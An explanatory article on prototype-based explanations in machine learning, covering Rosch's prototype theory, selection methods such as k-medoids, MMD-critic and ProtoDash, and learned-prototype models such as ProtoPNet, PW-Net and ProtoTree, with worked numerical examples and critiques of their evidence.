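# Prototype-based explanations for classifiers and reinforcement-learning agents, with learned and human-defined prototypes

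## What a prototype-based explanation is

A prototype-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output by pointing to a typical example that the input resembles. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make trained models understandable to the people who use or check them. Most of the work concerns images, where an explanation might read "this bird's head looks like that one". *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on one large family of such models, 42 of which deal with images. A smaller and newer body of work applies the idea to reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that act step by step in an environment and learn from rewards and penalties.

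Suppose a neural network drives a car in a simulated racing game, using only the pixels of the current view. The road bends left, the network steers left, and somebody wants to know why. A prototype-based explanation consists of a second picture, of an ordinary left bend, and a number for how closely the current view resembles it. The game is a real one called Car Racing, and papers that use it include *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, by Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, and *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, by Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023). The latter introduced the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), which rebuilds a trained agent around prototypes. In a similar example from the code's description, listed on the software index Ecosyste.ms as *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, the current view is closest to the prototypes for "turning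 left" and "accelerating", which the designers fixed in advance, and the high scores for those two produce the action.

In reinforcement learning, the view of the track is called the state, and what the car does next is called the action. Each action consists of a steering value between −1 (hard left) and +1 (hard right), plus acceleration and braking. The policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. The agent learned its policy by driving, with rewards for getting round the track quickly and staying on the road. A classifier has a simpler task because it only assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as bird species, and its output doesn't affect the next input.

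Inside, the two look much alike. An encoder, the larger part of the network, turns the input into a list of numbers, and a small final layer turns that list into an output. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy of such an agent as

π(s) = W f(s) + b

where s is the state, f the encoder, and W and b the weights and offsets of the final layer. The space of the encoder's outputs is the latent space. Distance in it is usually the ordinary straight-line kind, and a similarity score is a number that grows as this distance shrinks.

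Distance is measured between encodings rather than between pictures because the final layer receives only f(s). Two views with nearly the same encoding therefore get nearly the same steering, however different they look on the screen. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) argue in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that distances between raw inputs describe the data and carry little information about how the model works.

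### Prototypes and their neighbours

A prototype is an example, a part of an example, or a vector standing for one, to which new inputs are compared in order to explain or compute an output. Poché and colleagues reserve the term for representative cases from the dataset, while *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical imaging, includes anything that serves a model as an "explicit reference structure". A prototype can be a whole input, such as a frame in the racing-car example, or just part of one, such as a bird's head. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue for using parts with tabular data as well, where a part would be a handful of related columns, because nobody can take in a row of 500 columns at a glance.

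Several other kinds of explanation also show the viewer a picture, and they are easy to mistake for one another. The table shows what each might display for the same frame of the left bend.

| Kind of explanation | What it is | What the engineer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | A typical case | A plain left bend that stands for left turns in general |
| Nearest exemplar | The stored case closest to the input | Almost the same frame, from the previous lap |
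| Criticism | A case that the prototypes represent badly | A left turn during a skid across the grass |
| Counterfactual | The closest case with a different output | A slightly straighter road, on which the car does not turn |
| Influential training example | A training case whose removal would change the output | Possibly a frame with no resemblance to the bend |
| Saliency map | A heat map over the input itself | The original frame, with the inner edge of the road lit up |

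An exemplar is any stored case, so a prototype that is a real frame is also an exemplar, though few exemplars are typical enough to serve as prototypes. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, distinguishes similar, typical and counterfactual examples by whether they share the input's features and the model's prediction. A similar example shares features with the input but may have a different prediction. A typical example has the same prediction but may have different features, and a counterfactual shares the features but has a different prediction. If an engineer is studying how a driving agent takes a left bend, the typical left bend can therefore look rather unlike the one on the screen. A frame of the same bend from the previous lap will look much more convincing, but it shows very little about how the agent handles left turns in general.

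Criticisms show that the data are less tidy than a few typical cases suggest. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) expresses the explanation given by a prototype set as "you were classified like these cases". Criticisms add cases for which that explanation would be misleading.

To find a counterfactual among real cases, one picks the closest stored input for which the model gives a different output. This is straightforward when the outputs are bird species, but when the output is a continuous steering angle, someone first has to decide how large a change counts as a different action. The counterfactual shows where the model's output changes, whereas a prototype comes from a dense region of the data. Karolczak and Stefanowski consider prototypes especially valuable because they let a user check that the model is working in a region where it has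 known examples. That seems right only if the explanation shows the distance to the prototype along with the picture, because even a very strange input has a nearest prototype.

A training example's influence is the effect it had on the model during training. The direct way to measure it is to retrain the model without that example and see what changes, but this takes too much computation for large models, so researchers estimate it. Saliency maps mark where the important pixels are in the frame, without comparing the input to another example or showing how the model interpreted those pixels.

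### The idea in psychology and in older AI

The term "prototype" comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who argued in the 1970s that categories have better and worse members. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, uses the standard example of birds, with robins and sparrows as very typical members and ostriches and penguins as very atypical ones. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) ran six experiments to test the hypothesis that the most prototypical members share the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with other categories. Some people rated items for typicality, and others later listed the items' attributes. The ratings correlated strongly with how widely an item's attributes were shared within its category.

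Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed the main rival to prototype theory, exemplar theory, in 1978. It holds that people store individual cases and classify a new item by its similarity to them. Smith and Medin (1981) illustrate the contrast with birds. A prototype view has one summary description for the whole class, while an exemplar view has separate entries for robin, chicken and the pet canary. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) explains that prototype theory uses the distance from the new item to the category's prototype, while exemplar theory uses its distance to every stored case. The same paper reports a 1995 experiment in which five people learned two artificial categories of circles, which varied in diameter and in the angle of a line drawn inside. An exemplar model fitted their choices better than the alternatives, but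 the boundary between the categories was highly non-linear, which puts a theory with a single average per category at a disadvantage. Psychologists have not dropped either view, and *Studying Maps at Scale* (2025) describes both as part of the current consensus.

Rosch's prototype, on the usual reading, is an abstraction rather than an observed case. Prototype explanations in machine learning mostly show a real case, and often several per class, so they fall somewhere between prototype theory and exemplar theory. Their advocates still draw on Rosch. Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that people already categorise by comparing things with a typical case, so such a comparison takes a lay user less effort than a list of feature weights. This is a plausible reason to expect these explanations to be easy to read, but it doesn't establish whether the reader draws the right conclusion about the model.

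AI has its own tradition of reasoning from examples, called case-based reasoning, in which a system uses old problems to help solve new ones. Poché and colleagues describe it with a cycle taken from Aamodt and Plaza: the system retrieves the most similar past case, reuses its solution, revises the solution where it doesn't fit, and retains what is worth keeping. Explanation methods generally use only the retrieval step. They pair a neural network with a search for similar cases and show the results.

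### Explanations added afterwards and explanations built in

A designer can add prototypes to an existing model, which is called post-hoc explanation, or build the model so that it computes its output through prototypes. *ProtoX* explains agents post hoc. It leaves the trained agent unchanged, sorts the agent's behaviour into scenarios, and represents each scenario by a prototypical state. ProtoPNet, the best-known prototype model for images, computes its output through prototypes. It classifies an image solely by how strongly its regions resemble prototypical parts.

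PW-Net can be classed as either post-hoc or interpretable by design. Vamshi and Yang describe it as post-hoc because it starts from a finished agent. Kenny and colleagues call the result "interpretable-by-design" because the wrapped agent has to use its prototypes to act. Both descriptions fit, the first for the original agent and the second for the wrapped one. Although the prototypes produce the wrapped agent's actions, they may not explain the original agent's.

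Fidelity is how often, or how closely, an explaining model reproduces the outputs of the model it explains. For the racing car, one can measure it as the average squared difference between the two models' actions, and for a game with separate buttons, as the share of moments at which both choose the same button. Faithfulness is whether an explanation correctly describes what produced the output. Suppose the original agent steers by the colour of the kerb, and an explaining model steers by the shape of the road. On a track where every bend has the same painted kerb, the two could agree at every moment, so fidelity would be perfect even though the explanation would be false.

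Elhadri and colleagues argue for building prototypes into the model because post-hoc methods only approximate it and are never perfectly faithful. The argument is good for the similarity scores, because a model with built-in prototypes uses them to compute its output. It is weaker for the image beside each score, which may not show what produced the score. Le and colleagues insist that faithfulness needs its own test, such as removing the matched region and checking how the output changes. Of the 101 medical-imaging papers they analysed in depth, 26 give explicit explanations by parts or cases, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful. They chose many of the 101 papers because the designs were new, so the counts reflect what researchers propose more than what hospitals use.

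### Where prototypes come from

Somebody or something has to choose the left bend, and there are four ways for it to come about.

- A selected prototype is a data point that an algorithm picks to represent a dataset or class. The algorithm might group thousands of recorded frames by similarity and return the most central frame of each group.
- A learned prototype starts out as a vector with no picture attached. Training adjusts it together with other parts of the model. Usually the designers then replace it by the encoding of the nearest real training example, a step known as prototype projection, so that there is something to show.
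- A human-defined prototype is an example that a person chooses in advance to stand for a class, an action or a situation. An engineer looks through the recordings, finds a clear left bend and declares that it means "turn left".
- A human-corrected prototype is a selected or learned one that people have removed, replaced or steered. Elhadri and colleagues describe one project in which people inspected learned prototypes and threw out those that had latched on to irrelevant features, and another that re-weighted, re-selected and retrained prototypes with a model of human preferences. Both depend on prototypes clear enough to judge, and a patch that mixes several features gives the inspector little to go on.

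The frame on the screen could be identical in all four cases, but the conclusions a viewer can justifiably draw from it differ. A learned prototype reflects what was useful in training, while a human-defined one initially reflects only what the engineer meant by a left turn. Knowing that a prototype stayed fixed while the model trained does little to show which kind it is. Vamshi and Yang train one vector for each class of action, replace each vector with the nearest recorded state, and then freeze those states inside PW-Net, in the slots that Kenny and colleagues filled by hand. Their prototypes are therefore as fixed as the hand-picked ones, even though no person chose them.

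### Methods that share the word

Some well-known methods use "prototypes" for purposes other than explanation. *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) presents Proto-RL, in which an agent first explores an environment without any task. The agent learns 512 vectors, the prototypes, which summarise the states it has met, and it earns a bonus for reaching parts of the environment it has seldom visited. Yarats and colleagues plot the prototypes on a maze using the closest real states. The plot shows how far exploration has spread, but it does not explain any particular move.

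Prototype-based explanations are more likely to be confused with "prototypical networks". *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) presents a classifier that can recognise new classes from a few labelled examples. It encodes the examples of each class, averages the encodings to get a prototype, and assigns a new input to the class with the nearest prototype. On a benchmark of small photographs, with five candidate classes and five examples of each, it was right 68.2% of the time, against 60.6% for the best earlier method in the paper's comparison. But an average of five encodings is generally not the encoding of any picture, so there is no picture of the prototype to show a viewer.

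Snell and colleagues also worked out what the comparison amounts to. Write z for the encoding of the input and c for the prototype of a class. With squared straight-line distance, the score of the class is

−‖z − c‖² = −z·z + 2c·z − c·c

The term z·z is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest. The remaining terms are a weight vector 2c applied to z and the constant −c·c. They have the same form, W z + b, as the final layer of the racing agent whose steering needed explaining. Le and colleagues conclude that comparison with prototypes does not on its own make a model more interpretable than a linear classifier, and that interpretability depends on how designers constrain the prototypes, tie them to real data and validate them.

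## Prototypes selected from a dataset

The prototypes in prototypical networks have no corresponding pictures. An algorithm can avoid this problem by selecting its prototypes from the dataset, so that each one is a real case. It then needs a rule for what makes a case representative, and proposed rules can select different prototypes even from a dataset of four numbers.

### Medoids and means

The clustering method k-means, which has also supplied prototypes for agents, sorts data into k groups and represents each group by its mean. *BanditPAM* (2020) points out that the mean generally isn't in the dataset and may not be interpretable. For example, the mean of the measurements 0, 1, 2 and 10 is 3.25, which falls in the gap between 2 and 10. The mean of four photographs is a blurred image, and some data, such as recipes, has no mean in any ordinary sense.

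A medoid is the member of a group with the smallest total distance to the other members. *Faster k-Medoids Clustering* (2018) gives the definition as

medoid(C) = the x in C that minimises Σ d(x, y), summed over all y in C

where d is any measure of dissimilarity. For the four measurements the totals are 13, 11, 11 and 27, so 1 and 2 tie. If the last measurement were 100 instead of 10, the mean would jump to 25.75, but 1 and 2 would still tie. *K-Models* (2026) puts this robustness to outliers down to the requirement that a medoid be an actual data point.

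For several groups at once, the k-medoids problem is to find the k cases that minimise the total distance from each point to its nearest medoid. With k = 2, the answer here is 1 and 10, for a total of 2. The problem is NP-hard in general, as *BanditPAM++* (2023) notes, so people use good approximations on large datasets. The classic method, Partitioning Around Medoids, starts from a plausible set of medoids and keeps swapping one for another data point as long as the total falls.

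K-medoids does not use class labels, so if somebody wants to know what separates handwritten sevens from ones, it may well return a seven that most people would read as a one.

### Covering one class and avoiding the others

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, built the labels into the selection. They draw a ball of fixed radius ε around each candidate, and the candidate "covers" every training point inside its ball. Good prototypes for a class cover as many of its own points as possible and as few points of other classes, and there aren't many of them. The method therefore minimises

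(points not covered by their own class) + (wrong coverings) + λ × (number of prototypes)

A point that lies inside the balls of two prototypes of the wrong class counts twice in the middle term. Bien and Tibshirani usually set λ to 1/n, where n is the number of training points, so that the last term only breaks ties.

This is a version of the set-cover problem, which is also NP-hard, and they prefer a greedy algorithm for it. At each step, the algorithm adds the candidate with the largest gain, which is the number of points of its own class that it newly covers, minus the number of points of other classes that it covers, minus λ. The algorithm stops when no candidate has a positive gain.

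Suppose 0, 1 and 2 belong to class A and 10 to class B, so that λ is 0.25. With a radius of 1.5, the ball around 1 covers all of class A and nothing else, for a gain of 3 − 0 − 0.25 = 2.75. The algorithm then adds 10 as the prototype for class B and stops. With a radius of 9.5, the balls around 1 and 2 both include 10, so the best prototype for class A is now 0, at the edge of the class. Class B gets no prototype, because the ball around 10 would cover one point from class B and two from class A, for a gain of −1.25. So the choice of a "typical" member depends on the other classes and heavily on the radius. Bien and Tibshirani suggest setting the radius by cross-validation, which tests how well the resulting prototypes classify data held back from the selection.

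One test of the method used 7,291 scanned digits from US postcodes. The first 88 prototypes include sevens with and without a serif, but not sevens that look like ones. They also include many more zeros than ones, although the two classes are about the same size, because people write zeros in more ways. The number of prototypes a class needs therefore indicates how much its examples vary.

### MMD-critic

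Medoids and covers don't show what they leave out. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough to convey a complex dataset, so their method, MMD-critic, also selects criticisms. In their slides on the method, Kim and colleagues explain that this is because people tend to over-generalise from typical cases.

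MMD-critic needs a kernel, a formula k(x, y) for the similarity of two cases. It then compares the whole dataset with the set of prototypes by a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For n data points x and m prototypes z,

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

with each sum running over all pairs. The first term depends only on the data. The middle term makes the discrepancy smaller when the prototypes resemble many data points, and the last makes it larger when they resemble each other. The algorithm is greedy: it adds whichever data point brings MMD² down furthest, and repeats until it has as many prototypes as the user asked for.

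The four measurements are enough to follow it by hand, with the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2). Two points at distance 1 have similarity 0.6065, two at distance 2 have 0.1353, and the similarity of 10 to anything but itself is practically zero. The mean similarity of the point 1 to all four points is (0.6065 + 1 + 0.6065 + 0)/4 = 0.5533. The first term of the formula is 0.4186 whatever the choice, so with 1 as the only prototype

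MMD² = 0.4186 − 2 × 0.5533 + 1 = 0.3120

| Point | Mean similarity to all four | MMD² as the only prototype | Witness value once 1 is chosen | MMD² if added to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.435 | 0.548 | −0.171 | 0.233 |
| 1 | 0.553 | 0.312 | already chosen | already chosen |
| 2 | 0.435 | 0.548 | −0.171 | 0.233 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.919 | 0.250 | 0.115 |

The first prototype is therefore 1. To find the criticisms, MMD-critic uses the witness function

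f(x) = (mean similarity of x to the data) − (mean similarity of x to the prototypes)

A large positive value of f marks a region with more data than the prototypes suggest, and a large negative value marks one with less. The criticisms are the unchosen points where f is furthest from zero. At 0, f is 0.4355 − 0.6065 = −0.171, and at 10 it is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, so the criticism is 10. When the user wants several criticisms, the algorithm adds the logarithm of the determinant of their similarity matrix to the score. This term falls steeply when two criticisms are nearly identical, which keeps the set varied.

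If the user asks for two prototypes instead of one, the second is 10, with MMD² = 0.4186 − (0.5533 + 0.25) + 0.5 = 0.1153. Whether 10 is a criticism or a prototype therefore depends on how many prototypes the user requests. With 1 and 10 both chosen, the witness value is 0.132 at both 0 and 2. One of these two ordinary points becomes the criticism, so a criticism need not be an outlier.

Greedy selection has only a weak guarantee. The method's score for a set of prototypes is the first term of the formula minus MMD², with the empty set scoring 0. If adding a case never lowers the score, and each addition helps less the more cases are already in the set (a property called submodularity), greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. According to Szabó's (2017) lecture slides on the paper, the proof requires, among other conditions, that the similarity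 between any two different points be at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3) of a point's similarity to itself. For four points that limit is 1/85, but the points 0 and 1 have a similarity of 0.61. For 7,291 digits it is about one part in 388 billion. With a kernel that narrow, no case is similar enough to another to represent it.

Even with such a kernel, adding the first prototype can lower the score. With four points and similarities of at most 1/85, a single prototype scores at most 2 × 0.259 − 1 = −0.48, which is below the score of the empty set. The case for greedy selection therefore has to rest on its results in practice. In the example, it achieves the lowest possible discrepancy, although the pair 0 and 2, which ignores the outlier, would give exactly the same discrepancy as 1 and 10.

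ProtoDash (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) extends the method by giving each prototype a weight of zero or more. A useless addition can get a weight of zero, so adding a case never lowers the score, and the proof works for any positive definite kernel, though with a looser bound. On the four measurements, ProtoDash also picks 1 and then 10, with weights of 0.55 and 0.25. The weights show that 1 represents more of the data than 10, whereas MMD-critic counts them equally. ProtoDash can also choose cases from one dataset to represent another. When its designers gradually skewed a target set of handwritten digits towards a single digit, it selected more examples of that digit and gave them more weight.

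Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues, including Gurumoorthy, warn in *UniPROT* that weighting prototypes by importance can favour majority classes and leave minority classes with poor prototypes. Their method returns to equal weights and replaces MMD with a distance based on the work needed to move one distribution onto another.

### The Bayesian Case Model

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) proposed a way to simultaneously learn the clusters in a dataset, a prototype for each cluster and the features that matter there. For example, the prototype for a cluster of chili recipes might list fifteen ingredients, of which only a few make it a chili.

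The model is based on the assumption that the data came from clusters, each with one real observation as its prototype and a list of important features. Each feature of a new case comes from one of these clusters, so a moviegoer's profile might combine the horror films of one typical viewer with the action films of another. If the feature is important in that cluster, the new case usually has the prototype's value for it. Otherwise, it can have any value.

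The model defines "usually" by giving each possible value of a feature a weight of λ, or λ(1 + c) if it is the prototype's own value and the feature is important. In an example with cartoon faces, Kim, Rudin and Shah set λ to 1 and c to 50. If faces came in three colours and colour mattered to the cluster, the weights would be 51, 1 and 1, and on average 96% of the cluster's faces would have the prototype's colour. If colour didn't matter, each colour would appear in a third of the faces on average.

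A sampling algorithm fits the model to the data by repeatedly updating its estimates of the clusters, the prototypes and the important features, each based on the other two. On a set of recipes, the model found a chili cluster, with "Generic Chili Recipe" as the prototype and beer, chili powder and tomato as the important ingredients. A later interactive version lets people adjust the prototypes and features.

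### Early tests with people

Both papers tested whether people can use the prototypes. For the Bayesian Case Model, 24 participants each saw only the ingredients of 16 recipes and chose which of four to six clusters each recipe belonged to. Half the questions showed each cluster as the ingredients of a prototype recipe. The rest showed an equally long list of the cluster's most probable ingredients under latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard model that describes a cluster by how probable each ingredient is. Participants were right 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with the lists, a statistically significant difference. They took about as long with either and expressed no clear preference, so they apparently didn't notice that they did better with prototypes.

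This is decent evidence that a whole recipe conveys a cluster better than a list of common ingredients. The experiment didn't test whether showing the important features helps, because Kim, Rudin and Shah left them unmarked. It also didn't have anyone sort recipes using a randomly chosen member of each cluster, so the gain may come from seeing any real recipe, not the prototype in particular.

The MMD-critic experiment did include random examples, but it had only four participants, all men. They looked at photographs of six related groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and assigned a new photograph to one of the groups. Each man answered 21 questions, three of them for practice. Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces the experiment's description in slides on the paper.

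| What participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Randomly chosen images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All the images | 56% | 1.86 |

The standard deviations of the accuracies run from 20 to 41 percentage points, and according to the designers' slides, there were three participants. They called it a pilot study, and it can do no more than suggest that selected images beat random ones. The evidence for criticisms is even weaker. In the reviews that NIPS (2016) published with the paper, one reviewer remarked that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped just as much, and another complained that the paper included no comparison with outlier-detection methods. A later human study in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) didn't reproduce the advantage of adding criticisms. People scored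 50.6% with MMD-critic's prototypes and criticisms and 53.2% with its prototypes alone, a difference smaller than the reported spread of about 3.2 points.

### Data or model

The fox experiment tested whether people could tell which group an animal belonged to, according to the dataset's labels. Participants were not asked to predict the output of a trained classifier, which might have sorted the same photographs quite differently.

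A selection method can also produce prototypes that contain no information about the model. Suppose an engineer runs k-medoids on the pixels of a thousand recorded frames from the racing game. The resulting prototypes are typical views of the track. If the engineer then replaces the driving agent with one that steers into every wall and runs k-medoids on the same frames again, the prototypes will be identical, because they depend only on the recordings. Poché and colleagues accordingly distinguish using prototypes to understand data from using them to explain a finished model.

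Prototypes can be made to depend on the model by using it to compute the distance between cases. In *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018) note that MMD-critic suits data exploration but that nobody had extended it to explaining a model. They replace its kernel with one under which two cases are similar if a small change to the model's parameters would affect the model's fit to both in the same way. In their example of 1,200 points of two colours in a square, an ordinary kernel picks out the 40 points closest to a chosen green one, whatever their colour. The kernel computed from a fitted classifier also takes into account the points' colours and how the classifier's fit changes around each point.

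Models built from many decision trees provide a natural distance, under which two cases are close if they end up in the same leaf in many of the trees. *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) describes two methods, SM-A and A-PETE, that look for medoids under this distance. They use the same k-medoids objective as for the four measurements, with only the distance d changed. With SM-A, the user sets the number of prototypes, while A-PETE determines it automatically. The paper adds a step that marks which features matter to the model in both the new case and its prototype. For one apple in a fruit-quality dataset, these were size, sweetness and ripeness, out of seven features. The Bayesian Case Model also marks features, but those characterise a cluster of the data, and there is no separate classifier.

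Another option is to keep an ordinary distance and group the cases by the model's outputs. Bien and Tibshirani's method would do this if each digit were labelled with the model's prediction instead of its true class. The prototypes for "7" would then cover the images the model classifies as 7s, including any 1s it regularly misclassifies as 7s. These prototypes would describe the model's behaviour, but with distances between raw pixels they would give little indication of what in those 1s caused the errors.

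In their MMD-critic experiments on photographs, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo used a trained image network to encode each picture as 2,048 numbers and measured similarity between these encodings, but they grouped the pictures by the dataset's labels. The prototypes therefore show which pictures labelled as spaniels are typical in the network's encoding, not which pictures the network would classify as spaniels.

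One can measure how faithfully prototypes describe a model by giving each new case the class of its nearest prototype and comparing that class with the model's prediction. Karolczak and Stefanowski report satisfactory agreement for A-PETE on tree ensembles, though the trees don't use the prototypes to compute their outputs.

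## Prototypes learned inside a classifier

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built a network that classifies images of handwritten digits using only their distances to a set of learned prototypes.

The encoder turns the 784 pixels of a digit into 40 numbers. Each of the 15 prototypes is also a list of 40 numbers, and the network computes the squared distance from the input's encoding to each prototype. A final layer multiplies the distances by weights and adds them up to get a score for each digit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

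Because a learned prototype has no picture of its own, Li and colleagues added a decoder, a second network that learns to turn encodings back into images, and they display a prototype by running it through the decoder. On the digits, training minimises

classification error + 0.05 × (reconstruction error + R₁ + R₂)

R₁ is the average squared distance from a prototype to the nearest training encoding, and R₂ is the average squared distance from a training encoding to the nearest prototype. In a second experiment, with computer-generated cars, Li and colleagues removed R₁, and the decoded prototypes stopped looking like real cars. When they removed only R₂, some prototypes were very similar to each other.

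The weights in this network multiply distances, so a negative weight means that an image scores higher for a class the closer it is to the prototype. A prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the class "0", so an image far from it has a much lower score for that class. Most prototypes have their most negative weight for the digit they resemble, but one that looks like a 2 has −2.69 for "2", −4.82 for "7" and −4.14 for "8". Someone who saw only its picture would wrongly assume that it counts most toward "2".

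The network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar complexity. On the car images, it identified which of 11 angles the car was facing 93.5% of the time, compared with 94.2% for the ordinary network.

### ProtoPNet

Digits and rendered cars are easy to decode, but *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decoder fails to produce realistic images when the data are ordinary photographs. The paper's own network, ProtoPNet, has no decoder and compares parts of images instead of whole ones, so a bird's head and wing can each have their own match. The paper tests ProtoPNet mainly on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

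The encoder is an existing image network with its final layers removed and two small layers added. It turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each containing a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers called a patch encoding. Each cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels, but its numbers can also depend on pixels outside that square. A prototype is a vector of the same length as a patch encoding. Each species has ten prototypes of its own, for a total of 2,000.

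The prototype layer measures the squared distance d² from each prototype to each of the 49 patch encodings and converts it to a similarity score,

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001 and natural logarithms, the scores are as follows.

| Squared distance d² | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
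| 1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.22 |

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, so the matching part can be anywhere in the photograph. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. For each species, the final layer takes a weighted sum of the 2,000 scores, and a softmax again turns the sums into probabilities.

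Consider a model with only these two species and two prototypes for each, a head and a wing. Suppose that the patches of a new photograph come within a squared distance of 0.1 of the clay-coloured head, 1 of the clay-coloured wing, 1 of the Brewer's head and 4 of the Brewer's wing. Chen and colleagues start training with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. With those weights, the totals are

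clay-coloured: (2.40 + 0.69) − 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.22) = 2.63

Brewer's: (0.69 + 0.22) − 0.5 × (2.40 + 0.69) = −0.63

and the softmax gives the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of 96%. If the weights of −0.5 were zero, it would be 90%.

The table also shows how steeply the score rises near zero distance. An exact match scores more than thirteen times as high as a match at a squared distance of 1. If the photograph matched the Brewer's wing exactly, that match alone would reverse the decision, even though the head looked much more like a clay-coloured sparrow's. Readers of such an explanation should therefore look at the sizes of the scores as well as the number of matching parts.

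### Three training stages

In the first stage, training adjusts the encoder and the prototypes while the final layer stays fixed at 1 and −0.5. It minimises the classification error plus two further costs, each with its own multiplier:

cluster cost = average over training images of (smallest d² between any patch and any prototype of the image's own class)

separation cost = −(average over training images of (smallest d² between any patch and any prototype of another class))

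If the photograph above were a training image of a clay-coloured sparrow, it would contribute 0.1 to the cluster cost and −1 to the separation cost. Training can lower the total by moving the clay-coloured head prototype closer to the photograph's patches, or the nearest Brewer's prototype further away. The separation cost discourages a prototype for a feature that many species share, such as yellow feathers, because birds of the other species would lie too close to it.

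The second stage is prototype projection, in which ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest patch encoding from any training image of the same class. To mark the relevant part of that image, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the pixels with the top 5% of scores. The rectangle is an estimate of where the match lies, and critics have since questioned its accuracy.

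In the third stage, only the final layer changes. Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the size of the weights between prototypes and other classes, which pushes those weights from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues want to avoid reasoning such as "this bird belongs to one species because it lacks the features of another". Small negative weights can remain because the original procedure does not constrain the weights to be positive, although Elhadri and colleagues describe them as constrained in this way. *Beyond L2* (2026) describes the final layer of traditional ProtoPNets as dense, with every prototype slightly influencing every class. An explanation that shows only the ten prototypes of the predicted species omits these small influences.

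### What the projection theorem guarantees

Projection changes vectors on which the classifier relies, so it could also change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for images that the model classified correctly beforehand. The theorem depends on a number δ between 0 and 1, and its main condition is that no prototype moves far compared with its distance from the image's nearest patch. For δ = 0.1 the limit is about 5% of that distance. That patch must also remain the nearest after projection, and it must be fairly close to begin with if the prototype belongs to the correct class. Every class must have the same number m of prototypes, and the final-layer weights must be 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 for the others. The correct class then loses at most

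Δ = m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

from its total, and no other class gains more than Δ. If the two highest totals were at least 2Δ apart, the prediction stays the same.

Chen and colleagues summarise this as covering images that the model classified "with some confidence", which understates the confidence required. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class, 2Δ is more than 20 log 2, or 13.9. With a gap of that size, the model assigns the top species about a million times the probability of the runner-up. The theorem also assumes that the weights between prototypes and other classes are zero, but at the first projection they are still −0.5.

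Measurements from a later model, ProtoTree, are more reassuring. On the bird images, the average distance between a learned prototype and the nearest training patch was just 0.002. Accuracy was 82.19% before projection and 82.20% after.

### The accuracy of 2019

Chen and colleagues presented ProtoPNet at a conference in 2019. They tested it with six encoders on photographs cropped to the bird, and its accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%. ProtoPNet was more accurate than the same network without prototypes for two of the encoders, by 1.5 and 2.9 points, and less accurate for the other four, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Adding up the totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy on cropped photographs to 84.8%. On uncropped photographs, three ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7% individually and 80.8% combined, while the best ordinary network in the comparison reached 86.5%. A combined model still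 computes a weighted sum of similarities, but a reader checking it has three times as many prototypes to go through.

### Trees and shared prototypes

Even a single ProtoPNet compares each bird with 2,000 prototypes, which is far more than anyone will inspect. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replaced the weighted sum with a binary decision tree, which they call ProtoTree. Each branching point has one prototype, and the image goes right with probability

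exp(−d)

where d is the distance from the prototype to the closest patch. At a distance of 0.1, 90% of the image's weight goes right and 10% left. Each leaf at the bottom stores a probability for every species. The prediction is the average over all leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one.

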